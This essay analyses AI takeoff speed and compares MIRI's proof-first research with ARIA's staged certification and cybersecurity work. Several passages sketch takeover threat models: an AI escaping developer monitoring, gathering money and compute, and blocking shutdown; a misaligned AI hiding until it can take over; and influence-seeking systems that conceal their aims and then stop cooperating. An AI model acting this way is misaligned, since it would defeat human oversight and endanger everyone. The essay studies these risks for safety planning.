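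Faster progress would also make a four-month lead more valuable. At ten times the present pace, four months would bring as much progress as 40 months do now. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of Chan and colleagues' paper, warns that an intelligence explosion could turn modest leads into decisive ones. Rivals might catch up sooner by copying the leader's methods or using its published models, but a leader that expected a decisive advantage would have more reason to keep its methods and models secret.

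### Measurements below the critical threshold

AI progress so far has been fast and mostly continuous, with several close competitors. Someone who expects a gradual takeoff can reasonably treat this as evidence for their view. But all the evidence comes from systems below the critical threshold, so a sudden takeoff might not have begun yet.

The ability to take control of the world may behave more like a score on a single test than a broad index. An AI would probably have to succeed at many things in a row, such as escaping its developer's monitoring, getting money and computers, and preventing people from shutting it down. If the plan had 50 steps, and the chance of a mistake at each step fell from 10 to 1.25 per cent, the chance of success would rise from 0.5 to 53 per cent, as in the table above. With mistakes halving every four months, that would take one year, and Epoch's index could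 stay on its trend line throughout.

The scores also would not reveal a misaligned AI that was waiting for a good chance to take over, because the tests measure only whether an AI can complete the tasks it is given.

More data of the same kind may not settle the question in time. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop about automated AI research, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) found too little evidence to forecast how far the automation would go, and warned that an intelligence explosion might be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Forecasters can extend Epoch's line to any date, but nobody knows what score an AI would need to take control.

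## What build-first risks if takeoff is gradual

The build-first strategy puts years of work into a single launch. That may be the only launch that matters if takeoff is sudden. But if AI keeps improving in small steps at several competing companies, much of the work may never be useful.

### Proofs about the wrong machine

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied proofs that a machine uses to approve its own successor. These proofs require the goal to be written as a formula and the decision rule as a program.

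A neural network offers neither. Its developers start with billions of random numbers, and a procedure called *gradient descent* adjusts them slightly after each batch of examples to improve the network's answers. Nobody writes the network's goals or can yet reliably determine them from the finished numbers. The network doesn't approve the adjustments either, so a theorem about how a machine should judge its own rewrites doesn't apply to training. The theorem could become relevant once AI systems design their successors, but the induction has to begin with a machine whose goal people know.

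Gradual progress makes this mismatch more likely, because if each system is a slight improvement on one that companies already sell, the first dangerous system will probably use the companies' methods. A small group might find an algorithm that it could analyse if one new algorithm could lead straight to superintelligence.

MIRI anticipated this. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), it reported that its senior staff now expected *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly human-level AI, to arrive sooner. One reason was AlphaGo, a program that had beaten the best human Go players without any large conceptual advance. AGI that arrived sooner was also more likely to resemble existing machine learning.

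MIRI responded by trying to replace gradient descent with a method that people could understand from the start, rather than trying to make existing systems more reliable. Soares (2018) argued in *2018 update* that even major progress on reliability would leave an AGI built on similar principles too opaque to align. He admitted that MIRI's alternatives were "not going to sort cat pictures from non-cat pictures anytime soon".

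The theory had gone fairly well, but the leading companies were not building the kind of machine it described. MIRI rated its own progress on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). Research on how an AI can trust a smarter successor, which includes the problem from 2013, scored 3 in 2015 and 4 in 2016. Most of that progress came from probabilistic methods, which were replacing the earlier proof-based ones. Research on specifying good goals scored only 1 and 2 in the same years. In 2018 Soares said he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the 2013 problem.

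Soares wanted what he called *deconfusion*, concepts clear enough that people could think about alignment without talking nonsense. He did not expect theorems to apply directly to finished products. One of his comparisons was to interval arithmetic, in which a computer keeps an upper and a lower bound for each number instead of a single rounded value. The user then knows how large the error can be, though the calculations are no faster. Similar ideas might help people who build neural networks if the ideas reach them in time, so the loss under gradual takeoff is only partial.

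### A lead that never comes

By 2017 MIRI had made its plan less ambitious. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) proposed a "minimal aligned AGI", with only the abilities it would need to help end the acute risk period. People could then decide about the long-term future without being rushed. MIRI thought the most likely builder was a project with good security, trustworthy leadership and a large enough lead to spend substantial time on safety. It did not believe any existing project met all its conditions.

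Close competition makes such a lead hard to get. MIRI expected that most kinds of AGI would need years of extra work before anyone could align them. Suppose a project is four months ahead and stops for two years to do this work, while its rivals' capability doubles every four months. The rivals catch up after four months. By the end of the two years, five more doublings have made them 32 times as capable as the project.

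Larger developers can also pay for each step by selling the result of the last one. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) put the institute's spending that year at just over $7.4 million, most of it from donors. A company that began with the same budget and used sales to double its spending every year would be spending about $240 million a year after five years and $7.6 billion after ten.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik quotes a related argument by the researcher Anders Sandberg. As knowledge grows, a project needs specialists in more fields. A small group therefore can't get far ahead in all of them, and if it hires the specialists, it is no longer small.

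A large company could adopt the plan instead. MIRI expected that AGI might come from anything between a small start-up and a multinational collaboration. A large company would have the money and the specialists, but if its rivals were a few months behind, it would still lose its lead during a two-year stop.

### Evidence from weaker systems

A project that expects a sudden takeoff has little reason to plan around intermediate systems, because it doesn't expect to have them for long. In a gradual takeoff, the project could use them to find mistakes in its proof. Suppose the proof rests on ten assumptions about the machine and its surroundings, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being false. The probability that all ten are true is then about 60 per cent. If trials with weaker versions would expose four out of five false assumptions in time to correct them, the probability that no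 false assumption remains rises to about 90 per cent.

The build-first strategy allows such trials, and MIRI's research after 2017 included software for testing its ideas. But trials are most informative when the weaker system works the same way as the final one. By setting aside work on neural networks, MIRI gave up its own chance to learn from the systems that were improving fastest. Other researchers were studying those systems, so the world as a whole lost less than MIRI did.

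### The price of secrecy

In 2018 MIRI made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", keeping results inside the institute unless staff decided to release them. Soares wrote that "haste is essential" and that an insight about alignment might also help others build more powerful AI. He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks: MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers and raise money, outsiders would give it less feedback, and other researchers could not build on its results.

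Secrecy protects less if AI advances gradually. If AGI lacks only one ingredient, publishing it could give a reckless rival everything it needs, but if AGI requires a thousand insights of similar size, publishing one takes a rival only a thousandth of the way. The drawbacks of secrecy are much the same in both cases.

Soares thought secrecy would matter less if deep learning was already close to AGI, because MIRI's ideas would have little time to affect how companies built it. He was not confident enough of this to rely on it. Companies have since made rapid progress with gradient descent, the method MIRI hoped to replace, so MIRI's secrecy probably prevented little harm.

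Secrecy also had benefits that don't depend on takeoff speed. MIRI's researchers reported thinking more freely in closed meetings, where they didn't have to consider how each idea might be misused before mentioning it. Not having to write for outsiders also saved time. But when the research later failed, outsiders could not examine most of it to find out why.

### Why MIRI changed course

In December 2020 MIRI published a statement by Soares that the secret research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, partly because they were moving too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard they thought alignment was. Soares did not know whether the researchers had done the work badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong.

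MIRI's failed project was its search for a replacement for gradient descent, which it started in 2017. That failure does not show whether the original plan to prove goal stability could work, and MIRI continued its older theoretical research on a smaller scale.

MIRI made a larger change in 2023, when it began to put public communication and policy ahead of research. MIRI (2024) said in its *Mission and Strategy Update* that it wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. If they would not agree to that yet, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

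MIRI's two reasons were that it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and that the public and policymakers had taken the risk more seriously than it expected. Some of its staff had also found the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected, which made it more plausible to them that companies could reach dangerous AGI with few or no new algorithms. In a poll that autumn, the median estimate among MIRI's researchers was nine years until AGI.

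MIRI cited the pace of deep learning in 2017, 2018 and 2024, but it did not give takeoff speed as a reason for any of these changes. It mentioned the difficulty of the mathematics only as part of a broader doubt about the difficulty of alignment. MIRI could therefore have abandoned its research plan even if it had remained certain that takeoff would be sudden.

Gradual progress affected the new plan indirectly. In 2006 Yudkowsky doubted that a mass movement could succeed in time. By 2023 millions of people had used ChatGPT, a system far too weak to take over the world, and MIRI credited such releases with making governments more willing to listen. MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work.

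Lisa Thiergart, a researcher at MIRI, added a dissenting note to the update, arguing that research was the institute's greater advantage in the medium to long term. In June 2024 MIRI announced that its Agent Foundations team, which worked on the older theory, would leave at the end of the month and continue its work independently. Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that the change of strategy had "eliminated" the team.

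Yudkowsky and Soares have since rejected the idea that a careful project should try to win the race. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they argue that the builders' intentions don't matter because nobody understands AI well enough to control its goals. This objection applies at any takeoff speed, though a finished proof might have answered part of it.

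### The case for preparing for a sudden takeoff anyway

Someone who thinks takeoff will probably be gradual can still have good reason to prepare for a sudden one. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that if people can see problems with AI and fix them one after another, humanity will probably survive without much extra help. Additional work should therefore go mainly to cases where this process fails, such as a fast takeoff.

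Suppose a unit of work aimed at a sudden takeoff would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point if takeoff is sudden. A unit aimed at a gradual takeoff would reduce it by only 0.1 points if takeoff is gradual, because many other people would be working on the same problems. If p is the probability of a sudden takeoff, work on the sudden case is better when

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 0.1

Work on the sudden case is worth more than work on the gradual case whenever p, the probability of a fast takeoff, is above about 9 per cent. In 2018 Christiano put that probability at one in three, which would make work on the sudden case worth five times as much. If that work also reduced the risk by 0.05 points in a gradual takeoff, for instance by producing better tools for checking proofs, the threshold would fall to about 5 per cent.

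The argument assumes that gradual progress will attract enough of the right kind of work. Tomasik predicted in 2014 that society would "pick up the slack" as AI became more prominent. By February 2015, after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was published, he noted that a wave of publicity had come far sooner than he had imagined. MIRI's surprise at the public reaction in 2023 is further evidence that people pay attention as AI improves. The developers who tightened their controls after the agent incidents of 2026 showed that companies will act on a failure everyone can see.

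Christiano has described how gradual progress could end badly despite this attention. In the first of two accounts in *What failure looks like* (2019), people use AI to pursue what they can measure. It is easier to train an AI to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to increase an investor's wealth on paper than her real control over resources. For a while the results look good, and many people benefit. As AI systems make more of the decisions, what they pursue moves further from what people want, and people slowly lose the ability to change direction. This may happen without any accident clear enough to make them stop.

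In his second account, training produces some AI systems that seek influence. They behave well because people give more responsibility to systems that do. Developers remove the systems that obviously seek influence, which leaves those best at hiding it. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster disrupts normal life, and some of the systems stop cooperating. Their failure sets off others until people can't regain control.

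In either account, many people could work on AI safety and still overlook the failures that don't hurt sales. Extra work on those failures could then be worth much more than 0.1 points.

The calculation also assumes that work to prepare for a sudden takeoff will be useful if one happens. Proofs about a self-rewriting logical machine might not apply to a neural network that improved suddenly. Different assumptions change the threshold greatly.

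| Reduction in risk from a unit of work on gradual takeoff | Chance that the work on sudden takeoff fits the machine people build | Probability of sudden takeoff above which that work is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 100% | 9% |
| 0.5 points | 100% | 33% |
| 0.1 points | 10% | 50% |
| 0.5 points | 10% | 83% |

Wentworth's argument therefore supports preparing for a sudden takeoff more than it supports the build-first method. Work that helps in both sudden and gradual takeoffs may be better still. Suppose a unit of work on MIRI's off switch reduces the risk by 0.4 points in a gradual takeoff but by only 0.2 points in a sudden one, where governments would have to use the switch before takeoff began. Even if the proofs were certain to fit the machine, work on the switch would be worth more than work on the proofs unless the probability of a sudden takeoff was above one in three.

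## What staged deployment risks if takeoff is sudden

The staged strategy spreads its work over many years and domains, so a sudden takeoff would interrupt it. By then, some certified systems would be in use and some infrastructure would be harder to attack. These protections would help against ordinary attackers, but much less against a superhuman one.

### Unfinished hardening

Suppose an attacker could get into a power network in ten ways, such as through old control software, a supplier's updates or a fake phone call to an engineer. The operators have closed eight of them by the time a dangerous AI arrives. How much this helps depends on how well the attacker can use the remaining two.

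| Attacker's chance of success on each open route | Chance of getting in with ten routes open | Chance of getting in with two routes open |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 10% |
| 30% | 97% | 51% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 99% |

Closing eight of the ten routes removes about three quarters of the risk from the weakest attacker but almost none of the risk from the strongest. In a gradual takeoff, operators would face many weaker attackers first, so each route they closed would reduce risk immediately. In a sudden takeoff, they could go from facing the weakest attacker to facing the strongest before they had closed the last two routes.

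Proofs about software cannot prevent every cyberattack. In a May 2026 call for cybersecurity proposals, part of the programme that Dalrymple started, ARIA put the worldwide cost of cyberattacks at several trillion pounds a year. It attributed 30 to 40 per cent of this cost to attacks that don't rely on deceiving staff or compromising a supplier. An attacker who finds the software secure can still try to deceive staff or compromise a supplier.

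Governments are still funding early parts of this work. According to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), a British plan of 24 October assigned £70 million to a centre for software vulnerabilities and £60 million to a national "cyber shield". ARIA's programme ends in late 2027. In the May 2026 edition of Dalrymple's thesis, Ammann wrote that others would build its most consequential applications after that. If a dangerous AI arrived in 2028, most of those applications might not exist yet.

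### A dangerous AI without a certificate

A certificate limits only the system that has one. An AI that tried to take control would probably be a general system that a company had trained for research or programming and never submitted for certification.

Dalrymple's original plan dealt with this gap through an international agreement. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a mid-2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that all his work from 2022 to 2025 had assumed an agreement under which everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous would use his method or an equivalent one. Without the agreement, a developer who uses the method protects the world from its own AI but not from anyone else's.

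Partial adoption of certification would help if takeoff were gradual. Suppose ten developers each build one powerful system, and each system has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe without certification and a 0.1 per cent chance with it. The total risk is 65 per cent if nobody certifies, 11 per cent if nine developers do, and 1 per cent if all ten do. But in a sudden, local takeoff, the first system to pass the critical threshold may determine the outcome alone. If one developer skips certification, its system is likely to pass the threshold first, and the risk is then 10 per cent however careful the other nine are.

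### Certificates that no longer apply

Certified infrastructure might still resist an uncertified AI, but only under the conditions that its proof covers. The proof for the grid controller described earlier covers demand up to 300 megawatts above the forecast and the loss of any one power station. An attacker who switched on a million hacked 2-kilowatt heaters would add 2,000 megawatts of demand, which the proof does not cover.

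Engineers decide which conditions to include partly by how often failures have happened. If two large stations have failed together once in 50 years, leaving that case out adds about 2 percentage points to the yearly risk. This estimate holds for accidents, but an attacker can look for the cases that engineers left out and cause one deliberately. The arrival of a much more capable attacker could therefore turn a 2 per cent risk into a near certainty.

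In the first edition of his thesis, Dalrymple asked teams to focus their safety specifications on harm that the certified system itself might cause. This is a sensible starting point, but a certificate that a new power grid controller is unlikely to black out a city doesn't show whether someone else could cause a blackout.

Engineers can widen the range of conditions a proof can cover, but only up to a point. With enough batteries, a grid could survive the loss of two or three stations. But if an attacker can shut down all of them, no controller can keep the power on, so it is impossible to prove that one will.

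Software can have a stronger guarantee, because engineers can prove that a program handles every possible input correctly, including any that a superintelligence might devise. ARIA's turn towards cybersecurity therefore makes sense for a world with much better attackers. But the guarantee still depends on the layers below the program. A compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, can introduce errors, and the chip can leak secrets through its physical behaviour.

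Both editions of the thesis also include software that watches for data that no longer fit the world model. When it finds a mismatch, control could pass to a simple backup. This should work well when conditions change slowly. But an attacker might falsify the data or keep finding new methods while engineers revise the model. If a revision takes six months, attackers whose capability doubles every four months will be about 2.8 times as capable by the time it is ready, and those whose capability doubles every month will be 64 times as capable.

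### Confidence from early successes

The best practical evidence for verified software comes from HACMS, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. Its teams built flight-control software, including for a manned helicopter, and proved that it had important properties. Expert *red teams*, who attack systems to test them, could not break the software, as Ammann recounts in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*.

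The attackers in that test were human. People who think verified software would stop a superintelligence and people who think it would stop only humans would both have predicted the result, so it doesn't support one view over the other. The same would be true of ten years without a blackout on a certified grid.

People might still rely on such a record. A grid operator with ten good years might close its manual control rooms and put more equipment under AI control, which would lower the critical threshold. No one has yet used certified AI widely enough to show whether this would happen.

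ARIA has taken precautions against overconfidence. An independent red team, which also uses AI, will attack each team's work every eight weeks. ARIA also warned applicants that a specification may be incomplete and a list of threats may omit real methods of attack. Frequent tests keep the results up to date as attackers gradually improve, but they can't include an attacker far more capable than any AI the red team has.

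### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's programme has already had to deal with faster AI progress than it planned for. In 2022 Dalrymple expected his approach to take five to ten years, finishing between 2027 and 2032. In the podcast he recalled that Connor Leahy, a prominent campaigner on AI risk, had expected 30 to 60 years. Dalrymple now considers even his own estimate "kind of too late". He said the method would have to be ready already to prevent anyone from deploying an extremely dangerous superintelligence.

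In an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple explained why he was changing the programme. Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected at the time of its release. He had told colleagues that he would probably not select any team for the main phase of the machine learning work, because he expected ordinary commercial models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" They stopped that work, and the £18 million went to tools for modelling and proof.

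ARIA then changed the applications too, dropping the planned second phase for physical systems such as electricity grids, though existing first-phase projects could continue to their scheduled end. According to ARIA's page for the programme Dalrymple used to direct, the agency has instead put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA explained that rapid progress had disproved one of its hypotheses, that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

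In the May 2026 edition of the thesis, Ammann gives a second reason for the new direction, which is that an international agreement has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with software.

Faster progress made the specialised machine learning work less necessary, but it also meant the programme lost its planned demonstrations in physical domains. Those demonstrations might have shown governments and companies that they could profit from safe AI while they waited. The agreement to wait was how the original plan dealt with uncertified superintelligence.

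These events are not evidence of a jump. Dalrymple said a trend over four or five models changed his mind, not any single model. Suppose a planner expects AI capability to double every seven months, but it doubles every four, and a new model appears every five months. Each model then multiplies the ratio of actual to expected capability by about 1.45. By the fifth model, AI is 6.4 times as capable as the planner expected, even though its capability has grown at a steady exponential rate.

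ARIA's experience shows that a staged plan can run short of time when progress is smooth but faster than expected. It also gives a rough idea of how quickly such a plan can adapt. ARIA could make its first decision after a few conversations, but it scheduled the new cybersecurity projects to start on 1 September 2026, nine months after the November interview. A sudden takeoff might be over before a new project started.

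Dalrymple's hopes have also changed. He now thinks that rogue AI is unavoidable but that many systems will be well aligned. The aligned systems could use ARIA's tools to prove things to one another and then cooperate against the rogue ones. This plan needs no agreement among governments, but it depends on alignment in a way the original approach did not. Dalrymple compared that approach to handling uranium, where engineers put something unsafe into a container that makes it safe to use.

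Ammann still wants tools that work without blind trust in AI, but she treats it as an open question whether the most advanced models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030". Keeping them steerable would be hardest in a sudden takeoff, because alignment methods would have to keep working across a large rise in capability with little time to test them.

### Whether AI can write the proofs fast enough

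Faster AI can also speed up verification. Before AI could help, verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, or one person-year for every 340 lines. In a 2025 benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues, general-purpose models had to write programs and prove that the programs met given specifications. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in one programming language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third.

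A low success rate is less of a problem than it looks, because a proof that fails the checker costs only computing time.

According to SoTA Letters, in 2026 developers of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, used AI with no special training in proofs to rewrite the compression library zlib. They then proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. Nearly every computer contains zlib, so the result is much closer to practical use than a benchmark exercise.

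The property was also unusually easy to specify, since one sentence is enough. The specification for a power company's firewall would have to define which connections are legitimate, including those engineers need in an emergency. An AI can suggest a definition, but the company has to decide whether it is right.

The following invented schedule for protecting one power network shows how much such steps matter.

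| Step | Months without AI help | Months if AI writes code and proofs 100 times as fast | Months if AI also halves every other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on the specification | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Measuring the network | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Writing code and proofs | 24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Installing equipment and getting approval | 18 | 18 | 9 |
| Total | 60 | About 36 | About 18 |

A 100-fold improvement in proof writing makes the whole project only about 1.7 times as fast. To speed it up much more, the operators have to shorten the steps that involve people and equipment.

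Specifications take time to write because the relevant knowledge is scattered. ARIA's pharmaceutical supply chain team interviewed more than 80 professionals in its first phase. Even for a computer chip, the only description of how it responds to instructions is often hundreds of pages of ordinary prose, and engineers may discover an ambiguity only when two chips behave differently. Ammann expects human review of specifications to become more important as AI writes more proofs, because the remaining errors will be concentrated in the specifications. If AI produces 100 times as many proofs, people may have 100 times as many specifications to check.

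Installation can be slow even when a solution exists. Operators of critical systems already have a backlog of known security fixes, because they can't interrupt service whenever they like and some of their equipment is old. Regulators also need time, because before accepting a certificate they need good reason to believe that it applies to the installed system. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* predicts that AI will lower the cost of proofs, but that large projects may remain difficult and organisations slow to change for some time.

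Some projects can avoid part of this delay. A verified firewall can go in front of old equipment that would take years to replace, and a phone maker can send a verified component to millions of devices in an update. ARIA is looking for components of this kind. Its cybersecurity teams have six weeks to build and verify something, followed by a week of attacks and a week of review. If a takeoff lasted two months, each team would have time for about one cycle.

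Attackers have fewer slow steps than defenders. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the web browser Firefox within two weeks, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity. An attacker who finds a vulnerability doesn't need a regulator's approval or a maintenance window to use it. Until defenders have replaced the vulnerable software, faster AI can therefore speed up nearly all of an attack but only part of the defence.

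### Whether people can slow takeoff down

Slowing AI development would leave more time for hardening. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace that would gain "an extra year or two". Whether that is enough depends on how much AI speeds up the defensive work.

Suppose dangerous AI is one year away, and teams can protect every important network in parallel on the schedule above. They would need a delay of four years without help from AI, two years if AI only writes the code and proofs, and six months if AI also halves the time for the other steps. Amodei's extra time would be far too short without AI's help but enough in the other two cases. A more realistic plan would take longer, because the teams would compete for the same specialists and equipment.

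The measures that companies have proposed or taken would gain much less time. Lifland estimates that Amodei's proposed wait between models would delay fully automated AI research by only about two months. OpenAI's pause in August covered one kind of training and lasted two weeks. The US government opposes a general slowdown, and the Associated Press reported that President Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI.

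Slowing down also works best if it starts before takeoff. Halving the speed of a four-year takeoff gains four years, but halving the speed of a two-week takeoff gains only two weeks. Governments that waited for clear signs of a sudden takeoff would probably be too late to gain the years that hardening needs.

Dalrymple no longer thinks a coordinated slowdown is politically feasible. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he pointed to reports of a large Chinese project to end the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines are needed to make the most advanced chips. He argued that China's leaders have enough reason to expect success that they would not agree to slow down, even if the project eventually fails. He also thought people had come to see AI as less dangerous since about 2024, and in his earlier game, a drop in perceived risk can be enough to start a race.

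He conceded that a serious accident could change their minds, though he thought one unlikely. People would have to see that the AI itself was the problem, not ordinary misuse. The agent incidents of 2026 came closer to this than most earlier failures, but the responses so far have been measured in weeks or months.

Dalrymple still considers a narrower agreement possible, in which the United States and China would give only vetted organisations access to their most capable models. Neither country would have to stop developing AI for its army or economy, so each would give up much less than in a general slowdown. This could keep powerful tools away from criminals while operators repaired their software. It would not delay a misaligned AI inside one of the vetted organisations, where a sudden takeoff could begin.
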